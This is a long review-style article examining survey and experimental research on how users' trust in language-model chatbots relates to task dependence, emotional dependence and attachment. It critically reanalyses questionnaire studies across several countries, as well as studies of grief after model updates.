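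The British version of the LLM-D12 kept only one reversed statement, about using the model solely as a tool, and the Turkish version dropped it. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, gave a translation of the scale to 387 adults, most of them students. Removing the statement left 11 and raised the alpha of the relationship subscale from 0.81 to 0.88. The researchers attribute the statement's poor performance to its reversed wording, but they also suggest that users may now find it hard to separate a tool from a conversational partner.

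### What the 12 statements measure

The table paraphrases the final statements and gives the British users' average ratings, on the scale from 1 to 6.

| Statement | Subscale | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| I feel more rewarded when I complete tasks with it | Instrumental | 4.0 |
| It is my go-to for help with decisions | Instrumental | 3.9 |
| I turn to it even for decisions I could make myself | Instrumental | 3.8 |
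| I lose track of time while using it | Instrumental | 3.4 |
| I feel less confident making decisions without it | Instrumental | 3.3 |
| I feel somewhat uneasy making decisions without it | Instrumental | 2.8 |
| I treat it as a genuine companion | Relationship | 2.9 |
| I share details of my private life with it | Relationship | 2.5 |
| I use it solely as a tool (reversed) | Relationship | 2.4 |
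| It makes me feel less alone when I need to talk | Relationship | 2.4 |
| It makes me feel less alone, so I need others less | Relationship | 2.1 |
| It makes my social life more interesting | Relationship | 2.0 |

Only two of the 12 items, about feeling less confident and feeling uneasy, concern doing without the model. The other four in the instrumental group are about habit, enjoyment and absorption. The programmer who could stop tomorrow might strongly agree with those four and strongly disagree with the first two. Her instrumental score would be 26 out of 36, well above the British average of about 21, although she isn't dependent. The clerk at the insurance firm might also have to agree that the model is her "go-to", because her employer gives her no choice. The scoring instructions set no threshold above which dependence counts as a problem.

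None of the relationship statements is about distress at losing the model, so the subscale doesn't directly measure emotional dependence or attachment. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that relationship dependency is "not about emotional attachment in the traditional sense". They mean a tendency to treat a model as a social partner. A person could score quite high because a chatbot cheers them up on long train journeys, even if they would hardly notice its disappearance.

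Several statements also presuppose some trust. People seldom make a system their go-to for decisions, or consult it about choices they could make alone, unless they expect decent advice. Another statement is about sharing details of private life, which the developers say people do because they believe the conversation is private and non-judgmental. PT-LLM-8 also covers privacy. The developers report that perceived trustworthiness predicts both kinds of dependency, but some of that link may arise because both questionnaires partly measure trust.

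Answers to the statements within each subscale are consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 for the instrumental subscale and 0.91 for the relationship subscale. The second figure is partly due to repetition, because two of the six statements begin with the same words, "It helps me feel less alone", and these two have by far the strongest links to the factor behind the subscale. Scores are less steady over time. When Coşkun Aslan and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 55 people again a week later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.70 for the instrumental subscale and 0.68 for the relationship subscale. If nobody's dependence changed during that week, about 30% of the variation in scores was noise, though this estimate is rough because so few people were retested.

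The two subscales overlap a good deal. In the British data, their factors correlated at about 0.71, so they shared half their variance. One of the developers' tests counts a subscale as separate if its factor explains more of the variance in its own statements than it shares with the other factor. The instrumental subscale passed narrowly, with 50.4% explained and 50.3% shared. Other tests supported two subscales more clearly. Two factors fitted the answers much better than one, and another method put the correlation at 0.59. It therefore makes sense to report two scores. But many of the same people score high on both, so if trust predicts both, the result is less impressive than predicting two unrelated outcomes.

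Other questionnaires with similar names measure different things. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale adapts the criteria for internet gaming disorder, such as preoccupation and loss of control, while the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale covers information-seeking, task completion and intensity of use. A student who drafts every essay with a chatbot, but without preoccupation or loss of control, could score high on the dependence scale and low on the problematic use scale. Yan finds three kinds of questionnaire, covering impaired control, emotional closeness and handing over tasks, and no good evidence that they all measure the same thing.

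### The four markers of attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why young children need particular carers. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth extended it, partly by observing how children about a year old behaved when their mothers left a room and came back. An attached child tries to stay close to the carer and protests at separation. The child also uses the carer as a safe haven, going to them for comfort when frightened, and as a secure base, exploring more boldly because the carer is there. Psychologists later applied these ideas to adults, whose attachment figures are often partners.

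People who go to chatbots for emotional support are using them as something like a safe haven, but people can also find comfort in a radio programme or a helpline without becoming attached to it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) mentions a survey of students who used Replika, a companion app, in which 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. Ninety per cent also reported loneliness, so they were not typical students.

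Some evidence also suggests that people seek closeness with chatbots. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School in which some users said they felt closer to their AI companions than to most people. Frequent use is weaker evidence of this, because people also use search engines and weather apps many times a day.

The evidence for a secure base is the thinnest. De Freitas argues that attachment to an AI can bring "a sense of security and support that can make you more resilient". To show this, researchers would need to find that people attempt difficult things, such as applying for a job or making up with a sister, more readily because they have the chatbot to go back to. It wouldn't be enough for people to agree that they are less confident about decisions without a model, since drivers might say the same about satellite navigation.

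Questionnaires about attachment to AI only partly cover the four markers. The 15-item AI Attachment Scale, tested on 1,259 people, measures emotional closeness, the replacement of human contact and moral regard for the AI. Closeness here includes comfort, so it resembles a safe haven. But a person could talk to a chatbot to avoid human company, or think it wrong to insult one, without being attached to it.

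Distress at separation is difficult to study because chatbots are nearly always available. The best opportunities come when a company closes or changes one.

### Grief after a model changes

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after a major update to each app. In February 2023 Replika's owner abruptly removed erotic role play, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children. Some adult subscribers took the change as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering than GPT-4.

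The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about loss increased too. Users on both forums described their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". Among the posts that expressed a loss of attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

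Users of a photo editor would also complain if its owner removed a favourite feature, so the rise in negative posts isn't by itself evidence of grief. The descriptions of losing someone are better evidence. It is harder to say whether Replika users were more attached than ChatGPT users. Boles notes that the larger shift on the Replika forum is consistent with the app's focus on intimate relationships. But Replika also lost a whole function without warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised its release in advance.

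The percentages are also shares of posts, not people, so a few very upset users could raise them by posting every day. De Freitas points out that the team analysed language and made no clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are likely to be heavier users than most and to react more strongly than the average person. The study therefore shows that some people wrote about an update much as they might write about a bereavement or a break-up, but not how many of ChatGPT's users felt that way.

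Smaller studies that followed or observed users closely found similar effects. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, describes a Norwegian project that interviewed 25 Replika users over time. Updates and technical faults damaged their trust, made the chatbot feel like someone else and led to grief. Some relationships ended. In a Spanish study of Replika's Reddit community, people whose companions had been wiped wrote of pain, helplessness and "losing a lifeline".

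These accounts also show that trust and attachment can change independently. When an update makes a chatbot seem unfamiliar, people may stop trusting it within a day but still miss the old version for months.

### Neither attachment nor addiction established

Dolan reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The review checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed, against strict definitions of attachment and addiction. The studies showed that people form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but did not establish that the connections had all four functions of a full attachment or that users had a distinct behavioural addiction.

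The review doesn't rule out that some people are attached to chatbots. It covers few studies, not all of them about language models, and none from after 2025. The team had also lost their original search records and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they describe as non-exhaustive. The review's standard for attachment is so strict that many human friendships would fail it. But a strict standard is useful because if any fondness for a chatbot counts as attachment, the word no longer helps identify the people who would suffer if they lost it.

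Others find the language of addiction useful. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intense involvement with chatbots as a possible behavioural addiction. They cite early clinical observations that heavy use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. This is a viewpoint article, not a trial, but a clinician who waits for a settled definition may overlook someone who has stopped sleeping because of a chatbot.

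Product design is another reason to take the comparison with addiction seriously. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes companion apps that unlock new features for frequent users or make the chatbot seem to need a daily visit. It also cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who viewed the relationship more positively showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The respondents came from social media groups for users of companion chatbots, so they were probably unusually devoted.

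*Addicted, attached, or just delegating* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, and some researchers have borrowed their criteria from gaming and internet use. Two papers on the LLM-D12 questionnaire describe it differently, though they share three authors. The original paper stresses how poorly the addiction model fits. The Turkish paper says that the questionnaire measures dependency, not clinical addiction, but that its statements also capture features of addiction, such as using a model to regulate mood and feeling uneasy without it.

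The two sides can name the same behaviour differently. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief and anger over Replika's lost role play to withdrawal, but adds that clinicians might not be able to diagnose an addiction. An attachment researcher would see the same reaction as distress at separation. Intense sadness alone can't show that a Replika user was addicted, since a widower also grieves without being in withdrawal. Judging that requires knowing how the user lived before the update, for example whether they had tried and failed to cut down, or had neglected their children or job. Impram and Szabo's team likewise look for loss of control, the crowding out of other priorities, or continued use despite real harm. Forum posts written after an update rarely contain enough of that history.

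*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests a way to study the problem without first agreeing to call it "addiction". The editorial proposes that some people have particular trouble adapting when a relationship with one AI changes or ends, and that this trouble should predict lasting distress or disruption to daily life better than their general dependence on AI does. It presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. Researchers could test it by questioning users before a planned update and again some months later.

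## Trust and dependence on language models for tasks

In most of six surveys of language model users, people who trusted a model more also reported depending on it more for tasks. The link is moderate. In the three surveys detailed enough to compare, someone one standard deviation above average on trust scored roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation above average on task dependence, after researchers controlled for some of the person's other attitudes. The exception was a survey of Arab users, which found no clear link between trust and task dependence. All six surveys used questionnaires, so they didn't measure whether anyone acted on a model's answer.

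### The British survey

The 526 UK users who answered the LLM-D12 statements also rated their main model on the eight trust statements of PT-LLM-8. They completed short questionnaires on internet addiction, acceptance of AI, fear of AI and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys hard thinking). In a regression by Yankouskaya and colleagues, these five scores together explained 36% of the variation in instrumental dependency, the subscale closest to task dependence, and 20% of the variation in relationship dependency. Trust, internet addiction and acceptance of AI each predicted higher scores on both subscales, while fear of AI and need for cognition did not clearly predict either.

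The printed coefficients make trust look like the weakest of the three predictors. For instrumental dependency, they are 0.18 for trust, 0.31 for internet addiction and 0.37 for acceptance. The paper labels them β, but they can't be standardised. If the predictors are positively correlated, as these three very probably are, the variance they explain must be at least the sum of their squared standardised coefficients. For relationship dependency, that sum would be 0.57² + 0.21² + 0.11², or 38%, but the regression explained only 20%. Yankouskaya and colleagues also report a β of 1.36 for frequency of use, which is far too large for a standardised coefficient here.

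The coefficients are almost certainly in raw questionnaire points. Trust is scored from 0 to 80 and acceptance from 0 to 20, so one point is a much smaller share of the trust scale than of the acceptance scale.

Standardising the coefficients requires the standard deviation of the dependence scores, which follows from the variances of the individual ratings and Cronbach's alpha. The variances of the six instrumental ratings add up to 12.1 and alpha is 0.84, so the variance of the total score is 12.1 ÷ (1 − 0.84 × 5/6), or about 40.3, and its standard deviation is about 6.35 points. The standard deviation of trust was 13.63, which gives a standardised coefficient of 0.18 × 13.63 ÷ 6.35, or about 0.39. The same method gives the other estimates below.

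| Predictor | Instrumental, as printed | Instrumental, standardised (estimate) | Relationship, as printed | Relationship, standardised (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Internet addiction | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Acceptance of AI | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

By these estimates, trust is the strongest predictor of task dependence instead of the weakest. The estimates are rough, but they fit the rest of the paper, because they nearly reproduce both the 36% and the 20% if trust and acceptance correlate at about 0.5. A person one standard deviation above average on trust would score about 2.5 points higher on the instrumental subscale, which runs from 6 to 36. That is like agreeing one step more strongly with two or three of the six statements.

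Even 0.39 may understate how much trusting users differ from others. The acceptance questionnaire has only two statements, and one of them is "I trust artificial intelligence", so controlling for acceptance removes some of what the trust score measures. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe using relative importance analysis, which divides the explained variance among overlapping predictors. They report no weights in their results, however, so the paper doesn't show how much of the 36% trust accounts for.

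Trust also correlated more strongly with instrumental than with relationship dependency. The team compared the two correlations with Steiger's Z, a test for correlations measured in the same people. The result was 3.76, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 2 of 10,000 surveys. Measurement noise weakens correlations, but the instrumental subscale is the noisier of the two, so noise can't explain the gap. Some of the gap might come from the instrumental statements about going to a model for decisions, which presuppose some trust in its advice. Many users also disagreed with nearly every relationship statement, so those scores bunch near the bottom of the scale, which can weaken the correlation.

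The team ran a separate regression to predict instrumental dependency from how people used their language model. Each extra point on an 11-point frequency scale went with about 1.4 more points of dependency, and people who used voice as well as text scored about 2.5 points higher than people who only typed. Frequency, place, device and voice together explained 16% of the variation, less than half as much as the five attitude and personality scores.

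### The same questionnaires in other countries

For *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), 386 users in Spain answered translations of the same questionnaires. Trust had the largest standardised coefficient for instrumental dependency, at 0.28, followed by internet addiction at 0.25 and acceptance at 0.19. The five scores together explained about 26% of the variation in instrumental dependency.

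The standard deviation of the Spanish instrumental scores was about 6.5 points, so respondents one standard deviation higher in trust scored about 1.8 points higher in dependence on average. By comparison, Spaniards who used their model several times a day averaged 18.0 on the subscale, and those who used it less than daily averaged 13.5.

The Spanish data do not clearly repeat the British finding that trust matters more for task dependence than for treating a model as a companion. Trust's coefficient was 0.28 for task dependence and 0.21 for relationship dependency, and the difference was not significant. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because the British team compared plain correlations, while the Spanish study compared coefficients after controlling for other attitudes. The Spanish test also treated the two coefficients as if they came from different people, which makes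 a real difference harder to detect. Correcting for this would probably not make the difference significant. If the unexplained parts of the two dependence scores correlated at 0.5, the test statistic would rise from 0.8 to about 1.1, still well below the usual threshold of 1.96.

The Turkish results are harder to interpret because Coşkun Aslan and colleagues give no separate coefficient for task dependence. They found that trust predicted the two subscales jointly, with a Wilks' lambda of 0.953. This statistic is the share of the joint variation in the two scores that a predictor leaves unexplained, after adjusting for the other predictors. Trust therefore explained just under 5%, compared with about 9% for internet addiction.

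Given that figure, the correlation with task dependence alone, holding the other attitudes constant, was at most the square root of 0.047, or about 0.22. The equivalent correlation in Spain was about 0.25, so the Turkish link was probably a little weaker and could have been much weaker.

*Development and validation of the German version of the large language model* (Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026) found that trust was positively associated with both subscales among 402 German-speaking users. The paper notes that public debate about AI in German-speaking countries centres on data protection and oversight, so the association seems to hold even where the public isn't relaxed about AI.

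The Arabic version of the scale came closest to a null result for trust and instrumental dependency. *Measuring Large Language Models Dependency*, by Alshakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues, reports that internet addiction and acceptance of AI were associated with instrumental dependency, while trust was associated with relationship dependency. The British results showed the reverse, with trust more strongly linked to the instrumental subscale.

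The Arab sample had 250 people. A survey of that size would almost always detect a correlation of 0.25, the Spanish figure, but would miss a correlation of 0.1 about two times in three. The failure to find a link is therefore evidence against a link as strong as the Spanish one in that population, but a weak link could easily have gone unnoticed.

Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, predicted task dependence poorly. Its coefficient was indistinguishable from zero in Spain (−0.04) and not significant in Turkey. The Turkish questionnaire on need for cognition was rather unreliable (alpha of 0.62), but the Spanish one had an alpha of 0.87, so measurement noise doesn't fully explain the weak results. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy thinking may also hand work to a model, to get through more of it. A user's opinion of the model seems to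 predict task dependence better than need for cognition does.

Most of this dependence was mild. Most respondents disagreed with the two instrumental statements about feeling less confident and feeling uneasy without a model, which averaged 2.5 and 2.1 out of 6 in Spain and 1.9 and 2.0 in Turkey. The statements about habit and enjoyment contributed more to the total scores, and trust may predict those better than it predicts difficulty in coping without the model. Researchers could test this by correlating trust with the two statements about doing without a model.

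### Chinese students

The strongest link between trust and dependence, a correlation of 0.60 (36% shared variance), comes from *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed university students in China between late April and late May 2026, using different questionnaires in which students rated statements from 1 to 5. One of the dependence statements was about finding tasks harder to finish without AI, which is closer to task dependence than most of the LLM-D12 statements are.

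The standard deviation was 1.16 points for trust and 1.22 for dependence. A student one standard deviation above average on trust would be expected to score about 3.9 on dependence, which is about 0.73 points (0.60 × 1.22) above the average of 3.17. Individual students still varied widely. Guessing a student's dependence from their trust score would typically miss by 0.97 points, compared with 1.22 for guessing the average for everyone.

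Zhu and colleagues also asked how much students felt that AI made them more capable (empowerment) and how much they worried about its harms (threat). With both held constant, the standardised coefficient for trust was 0.455, so one standard deviation more trust went with about 0.56 points more dependence. The 0.56 is approximate because the coefficient is corrected for measurement noise, but the standard deviation of dependence used to convert it to points (1.22) is not.

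Zhu and colleagues mainly studied how these attitudes are related. Students who felt more empowered by AI also reported more dependence on it, with a total standardised coefficient of 0.478. The researchers split this total into an indirect association through trust and a direct one. Empowerment predicted trust (0.576) and trust predicted dependence (0.455), so the indirect association is 0.576 × 0.455, or 0.262. The direct association is the remaining 0.216. The path through trust therefore makes up 0.262 ÷ 0.478, or about 55%, of the total.

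Students who worried more about AI trusted it less and reported less dependence on it. Trust accounted for about 43% of the association between worry and dependence.

Trust "carries" its share only in a statistical sense. Zhu and colleagues point out that their model's good fit is not evidence for the direction of the effects it assumes, and it would fit exactly as well if dependence came before trust. The split between trust and empowerment also depends on the two being different things. A student who finds AI useful would agree with both the sample trust statement, "I believe that AI can provide valuable support in most situations", and the sample empowerment statement, "Using AI makes me feel more capable of completing tasks". The team's statistical checks did support two separate scores, which correlated at 0.53, but some of the share credited to trust may belong to a belief that AI is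 useful.

The link between trust and dependence also looked stronger among frequent users. The coefficient was 0.29 for students who rarely used AI, 0.44 for those who used it one to three times a week, and 0.59 for those who used it at least four times a week. Zhu and colleagues are right to treat this as a pattern to check in later research, because only 73 students rarely used AI and the difference between 0.29 and 0.59 falls just short of statistical significance. If the pattern is real, it may be because regular users have seen enough of a model's work for their trust to guide which tasks they give it.

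The sample has weaknesses. The team collected 739 questionnaires and kept 360. They discarded questionnaires that students had finished in under a minute, that gave the same answer to more than ten questions in a row, or that contained "logical inconsistencies". The first two rules are ordinary ways to remove careless answers. The third could bias the result, depending on what counted as inconsistent. For example, if the team had discarded students who reported high dependence and low trust, that alone would have raised the correlation. Half of the remaining students were in their first year, and the team recruited students through course groups and social media.

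### When trust matters more for some people

In *Problematic Dependency on Large Language Models vs. Attitudes Towards Them*, Rizvi, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2025) studied 526 UK and 250 Arab users to find out whether trust changes how strongly other attitudes predict dependence, an effect called **moderation**. In the analysis of the Chinese students, by contrast, trust was a step between one attitude and dependence.

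In both samples, people who were more accepting of AI reported more dependence. Among the UK users, this link was stronger for those who trusted their model more. For example, a British accountant who is enthusiastic about AI and trusts the model she uses would tend to depend on it a good deal, while a colleague who is also enthusiastic but doesn't trust his model may still do his own spreadsheets.

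In a regression, moderation appears as a product of two predictors:

dependence = *a* + *b* × acceptance + *c* × trust + *d* × (acceptance × trust)

In this invented example, *b* is 0.2, *c* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.1, and every score is measured in standard deviations from the average. The slope for acceptance is then 0.2 + 0.1 × trust. It is 0.3 for people one standard deviation above average on trust and 0.1 for people one standard deviation below. If *d* were zero, the slope would be 0.2 for everyone.

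In the formula, the slope for trust is 0.3 + 0.1 × acceptance, so dependence rises more steeply with trust among people who accept AI more. Rizvi and colleagues describe trust as strengthening the link between acceptance and dependence, but their data would equally support saying that acceptance strengthens the link between trust and dependence. One of the two acceptance statements is also about trusting AI, so the trust and acceptance scores partly measure the same attitude. A simpler explanation for the product term, then, is that dependence might just rise more steeply among people with the most favourable attitude.

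The pattern was different among the Arab users. Those who feared AI tended to report less dependence, and this link was stronger among those who trusted their model. This may be because people who distrust a model don't depend on it much anyway, which leaves fear little to reduce. The overall link between fear and dependence was weak in both samples.

The same result may explain why the Arabic LLM-D12 study found no link between trust and task dependence. If fear and trust interact in this way, trust goes with more dependence among people who have little fear of AI, and with less dependence, or none, among those who fear it a lot. These opposing patterns could cancel out in an average over all users. Nobody has tested this directly, but an easy test would be to plot dependence against trust separately for more and less fearful users.

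The two samples don't establish a cultural difference. Trust had a significant moderating effect for acceptance in one sample and for fear in the other, but an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when its size differs only slightly between them. The Arab sample was also less than half the size of the British one, so the researchers were less likely to detect in it the pattern they found in Britain.

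### How many separate samples there are

Three teams have reported on the same 526 UK users, so the literature is smaller than the number of papers suggests. Two are Yankouskaya and colleagues and Rizvi and colleagues. The third, Rahman, Ali and Yankouskaya (2026), in *Uncovering the Nexus Between Attitudes Toward LLMs and Problematic Dependency on Them*, sorted the users into two profiles by their dependence and their attitudes to AI. One group was more accepting of AI, found it more helpful in personal life and had higher levels of depression and anxiety. The other used models pragmatically and showed little sign of treating them as companions. The team did not use trust scores to define the profiles.

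The three papers almost certainly describe the same people, since they have the same number of participants, the same country and overlapping authors. Any agreement between them is therefore not replication. The 250 Arab users in Rizvi and colleagues' paper are probably also the 250 in the Arabic validation. The British survey that introduced PT-LLM-8 may share participants with the LLM-D12 survey, since their data collection periods overlap and their average trust scores are almost equal.

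That leaves six independent samples (British, Arab, Turkish, Spanish, German-speaking and Chinese), with about 2,300 people in total. Five of the six used the same dependence and trust questionnaires, and Yankouskaya and Raian Ali co-wrote the British, Arab, Turkish and German-speaking studies. A flaw in either questionnaire would therefore affect most of the evidence. The Chinese study is valuable because different researchers used different questionnaires and still found a link, which was stronger than in the other samples.

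The samples are also mostly young and, apart from the Chinese one, consist largely of committed users. The Spanish survey included only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. The choice of questionnaires seems a more likely reason than this selection for the difference between the Chinese result and the others. Excluding people with low scores usually weakens a correlation, because it leaves less variation to explain, but the Chinese figures don't show a weaker link among frequent users.

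### Whether trust scores predict behaviour

Because people answered the questions about trust and dependence together, their style of answering could have inflated the correlations. For example, if trust and dependence really correlate at 0.4, but 15% of the variation in each score comes from a habit of giving high marks, the two scores will correlate at 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15, or 0.49.

The British and Chinese teams both checked for this problem by testing whether a single factor could account for all the answers. It could not in either survey. This result rules out the extreme case in which every questionnaire measures only one general attitude, but the test would easily miss a habit that accounted for 15% of the variation. Zhu and colleagues accept that they can't exclude such a bias.

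They also found that students' ratings of AI as empowering and as threatening correlated at only 0.03. Students who gave high marks to everything would have pushed that correlation up, so indiscriminate agreement was probably rare. A general liking for AI is harder to rule out, and it could hide a habit of agreeing because it would raise the empowerment ratings and lower the threat ratings.

Even an accurate correlation between two questionnaires wouldn't show that people who trust a model more act on more of its answers. Lee and See pointed out that people may trust a system and still not use it.

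Frequency of use is the closest these surveys come to measuring behaviour, though it is also self-reported. In Britain, Spain and Germany, more frequent users tended to report more task dependence. But frequency barely predicted PT-LLM-8 scores once the researchers controlled for helpfulness, so trust may have more to do with how people feel about using a model than with how often they use it. That evidence is weak because nearly everyone surveyed was a heavy user.

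Frequency is a crude measure of reliance, since two people who each send a model ten questions a day may treat the answers very differently. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses a more informative definition, based on whether the student or the model controls the ideas in a piece of writing and how critically the student evaluates the model's text before using it. The study measured this with a 20-item questionnaire, so its results depend on students knowing and admitting how they work. Researchers could compare the answers with saved drafts, which would show how much of the model's text each student kept.

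A more direct test would measure people's trust and, a week later, give them questions along with a model's answers, counting how often each person gave up their own answer for the model's. It would need plenty of questions, because a handful would measure each person's habits poorly, and noisy measurement makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If the true correlation between trust and reliance were 0.6, but the trust score had a reliability of 0.9 and the count only 0.5, the expected correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.4. The researchers should also count switches to right and wrong answers separately, because a person who trusts an accurate model and usually follows it will rely on it a great deal but may seldom be misled.

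## Trust, emotional dependence and attachment

In the LLM-D12 surveys, people who trusted a model more were also more likely to treat it as a companion, though in Britain trust was more strongly linked to task dependence. The surveys did not measure whether people would be distressed to lose the model, but a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did. Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the end were also more emotionally dependent on it, even after accounting for how dependent they had been after the first week. The difference was small, though, and the researchers did not randomise trust.

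### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked US adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. The team randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a formal, neutral voice, or spoke to a livelier, more emotional one. They chose their own topics or received a daily prompt that was either personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so most did little more than the minimum, although one person averaged nearly 28.

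Participants rated five statements from 1 to 5, and the average rating was the measure of emotional dependence. The statements included feeling an unbearable emptiness when the chatbot "distances itself" and always needing it to be available. A separate questionnaire on problematic use covered problems such as losing sleep over the chatbot, hiding how much one uses it and failing to cut down. After the first week, the averages were 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, close to the lowest possible score of 1. Average dependence did not clearly rise over the following weeks.

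Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the form and topic of conversations, which could show whether either affected dependence. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, they report slightly lower final dependence for the neutral voice (by 0.07 points) and the lively voice (0.11) than for text, and for personal prompts than for a free choice of topic (0.06). These results are less certain than they look, because the statistics printed with the regressions fit 4,905 rows of data, exactly five for each participant, which suggests the team counted everyone five times. That would make the standard errors, which measure how far chance could have shifted an estimate, less than half as large as they should be. In another analysis, which allowed for repeated measurements of the same person, none of the assigned voices or topics clearly changed dependence. People who talked to the chatbot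 for longer each day were more dependent in both analyses, but they had chosen how long to talk.

At the end of the four weeks, participants rated their trust in the chatbot on ten statements, from 1 to 7. Five covered cognitive trust, in its reliability and competence, and five covered affective trust, in its warmth and the emotional security it offered. The results include only one trust coefficient for each outcome, not separate ones for the two kinds of trust. Higher trust went with more emotional dependence (0.13) and more problematic use (0.05), but had no clear link with loneliness or with how much people saw family and friends. The regression controlled for starting scores on all four outcomes, daily use, and dozens of other traits and opinions. It seems to have counted each person only once, since its standard errors for the voices and topics are about twice as large as in the other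 regressions.

### How large the link is

Fang and colleagues don't state the units of the trust coefficients, but the appendix suggests that trust was in raw questionnaire points. The intercept for emotional dependence, which is the score the regression predicts for someone with zero on every predictor, is −1.15. If the team had rescaled people's traits and opinions so that zero meant an average answer, the intercept should have been roughly 0, because average dependence was about 1.4 and the starting scores alone contribute about that much.

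On that reading, each additional point of trust on the 7-point scale goes with 0.13 more points of dependence on the 5-point scale. A person who rates their trust at 6 would score 0.39 points higher on dependence than a similar person who rates it at 3, which is about the same as agreeing one step more strongly with two of the five statements. The standard error is 0.04, so the true slope probably lies between about 0.05 and 0.21. If the guess about units is wrong and 0.13 is the difference per standard deviation of trust, the link is still modest, at about 0.18 standard deviations of dependence.

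When most people score near the bottom of a scale, an average slope can hide large differences between them. Dependence may have been unrelated to trust in most participants and risen steeply with it in a few. A more even relationship across all participants could produce the same coefficient, but a steep rise in a few would matter much more to anyone trying to protect users.

A bigger problem is that the team measured dependence every week but trust only at the end, so the study can't show how much participants trusted the chatbot before their dependence changed. A participant might have become dependent first and then rated the chatbot as trustworthy. Fang and colleagues treat the findings about users' opinions as hypotheses for later studies to test. The questions they registered in advance were about voices and topics, not trust.

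The regressions relate 47 predictors to four outcomes, which gives 188 coefficients. About nine of these would be statistically significant at the usual threshold even if none of the links were real. Trust's link with emotional dependence is well past that threshold and is less likely to be due to chance than trust's link with problematic use, which has a coefficient of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.02.

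The long list of controls also makes the result harder to interpret. Among other things, the regression controlled for how knowledgeable, intelligent and human the chatbot seemed, and whether participants saw it as a friend. These are some of the reasons people trust a chatbot, so it is hard to say what kind of trust is left after controlling for them. Still, the coefficient for trust was about three times the one for seeing the chatbot as a friend (0.04), which participants also rated from 1 to 7.

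Finally, about three in five of the people who enrolled are missing from the analysis. The team excluded people who missed several daily tasks in a row or answered surveys late. People who disliked or distrusted the chatbot may have been more likely to do so, and the study therefore provides little evidence about them.

### Trust in what?

Fang and colleagues report the two kinds of trust together, so we can't tell from their results which one matters for emotional dependence. Suppose a man describes an argument with his sister to a chatbot and asks whether he was unfair. He can't check the reply and may not care much whether it is right, but he does care that the chatbot won't mock him and that his sister will never read what he wrote. If he asked about his tax return, he would put up with a curt reply as long as the figures were correct.

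In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested what makes people trust a chatbot and what makes them feel close to it. They recruited 115 people, with an average age of 21, from the University of Southern California's volunteer pool and the Los Angeles area. Each had 18 interactions with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0, for a total of more than 2,000. For about half the participants, they instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (understanding what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling).

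After every two interactions, participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how human it seemed, and picked the picture of two overlapping circles that best showed how close they felt to it. The table shows how many points these measures changed, on 7-point scales, when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

| Trait | Trust | Closeness | Seeming human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | +0.41 | no clear change |
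| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.76 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | no clear change | +0.27 | +0.49 |

The chatbot's competence raised participants' trust nearly four times as much as its warmth did, while its warmth raised closeness nearly twice as much as its competence did. Most of the gain in trust came between minimal and medium competence (1.97 points), so participants mainly withheld trust from a chatbot that seemed incompetent. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle felt closer to the chatbot than those who discussed biology or history (2.5 versus 1.7), but their trust was not clearly higher.

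Telling the chatbot to show more cognitive empathy raised ratings of its competence by 0.80 points but ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31. The extra trust may therefore have come from the chatbot's answers seeming more competent rather than more empathetic.

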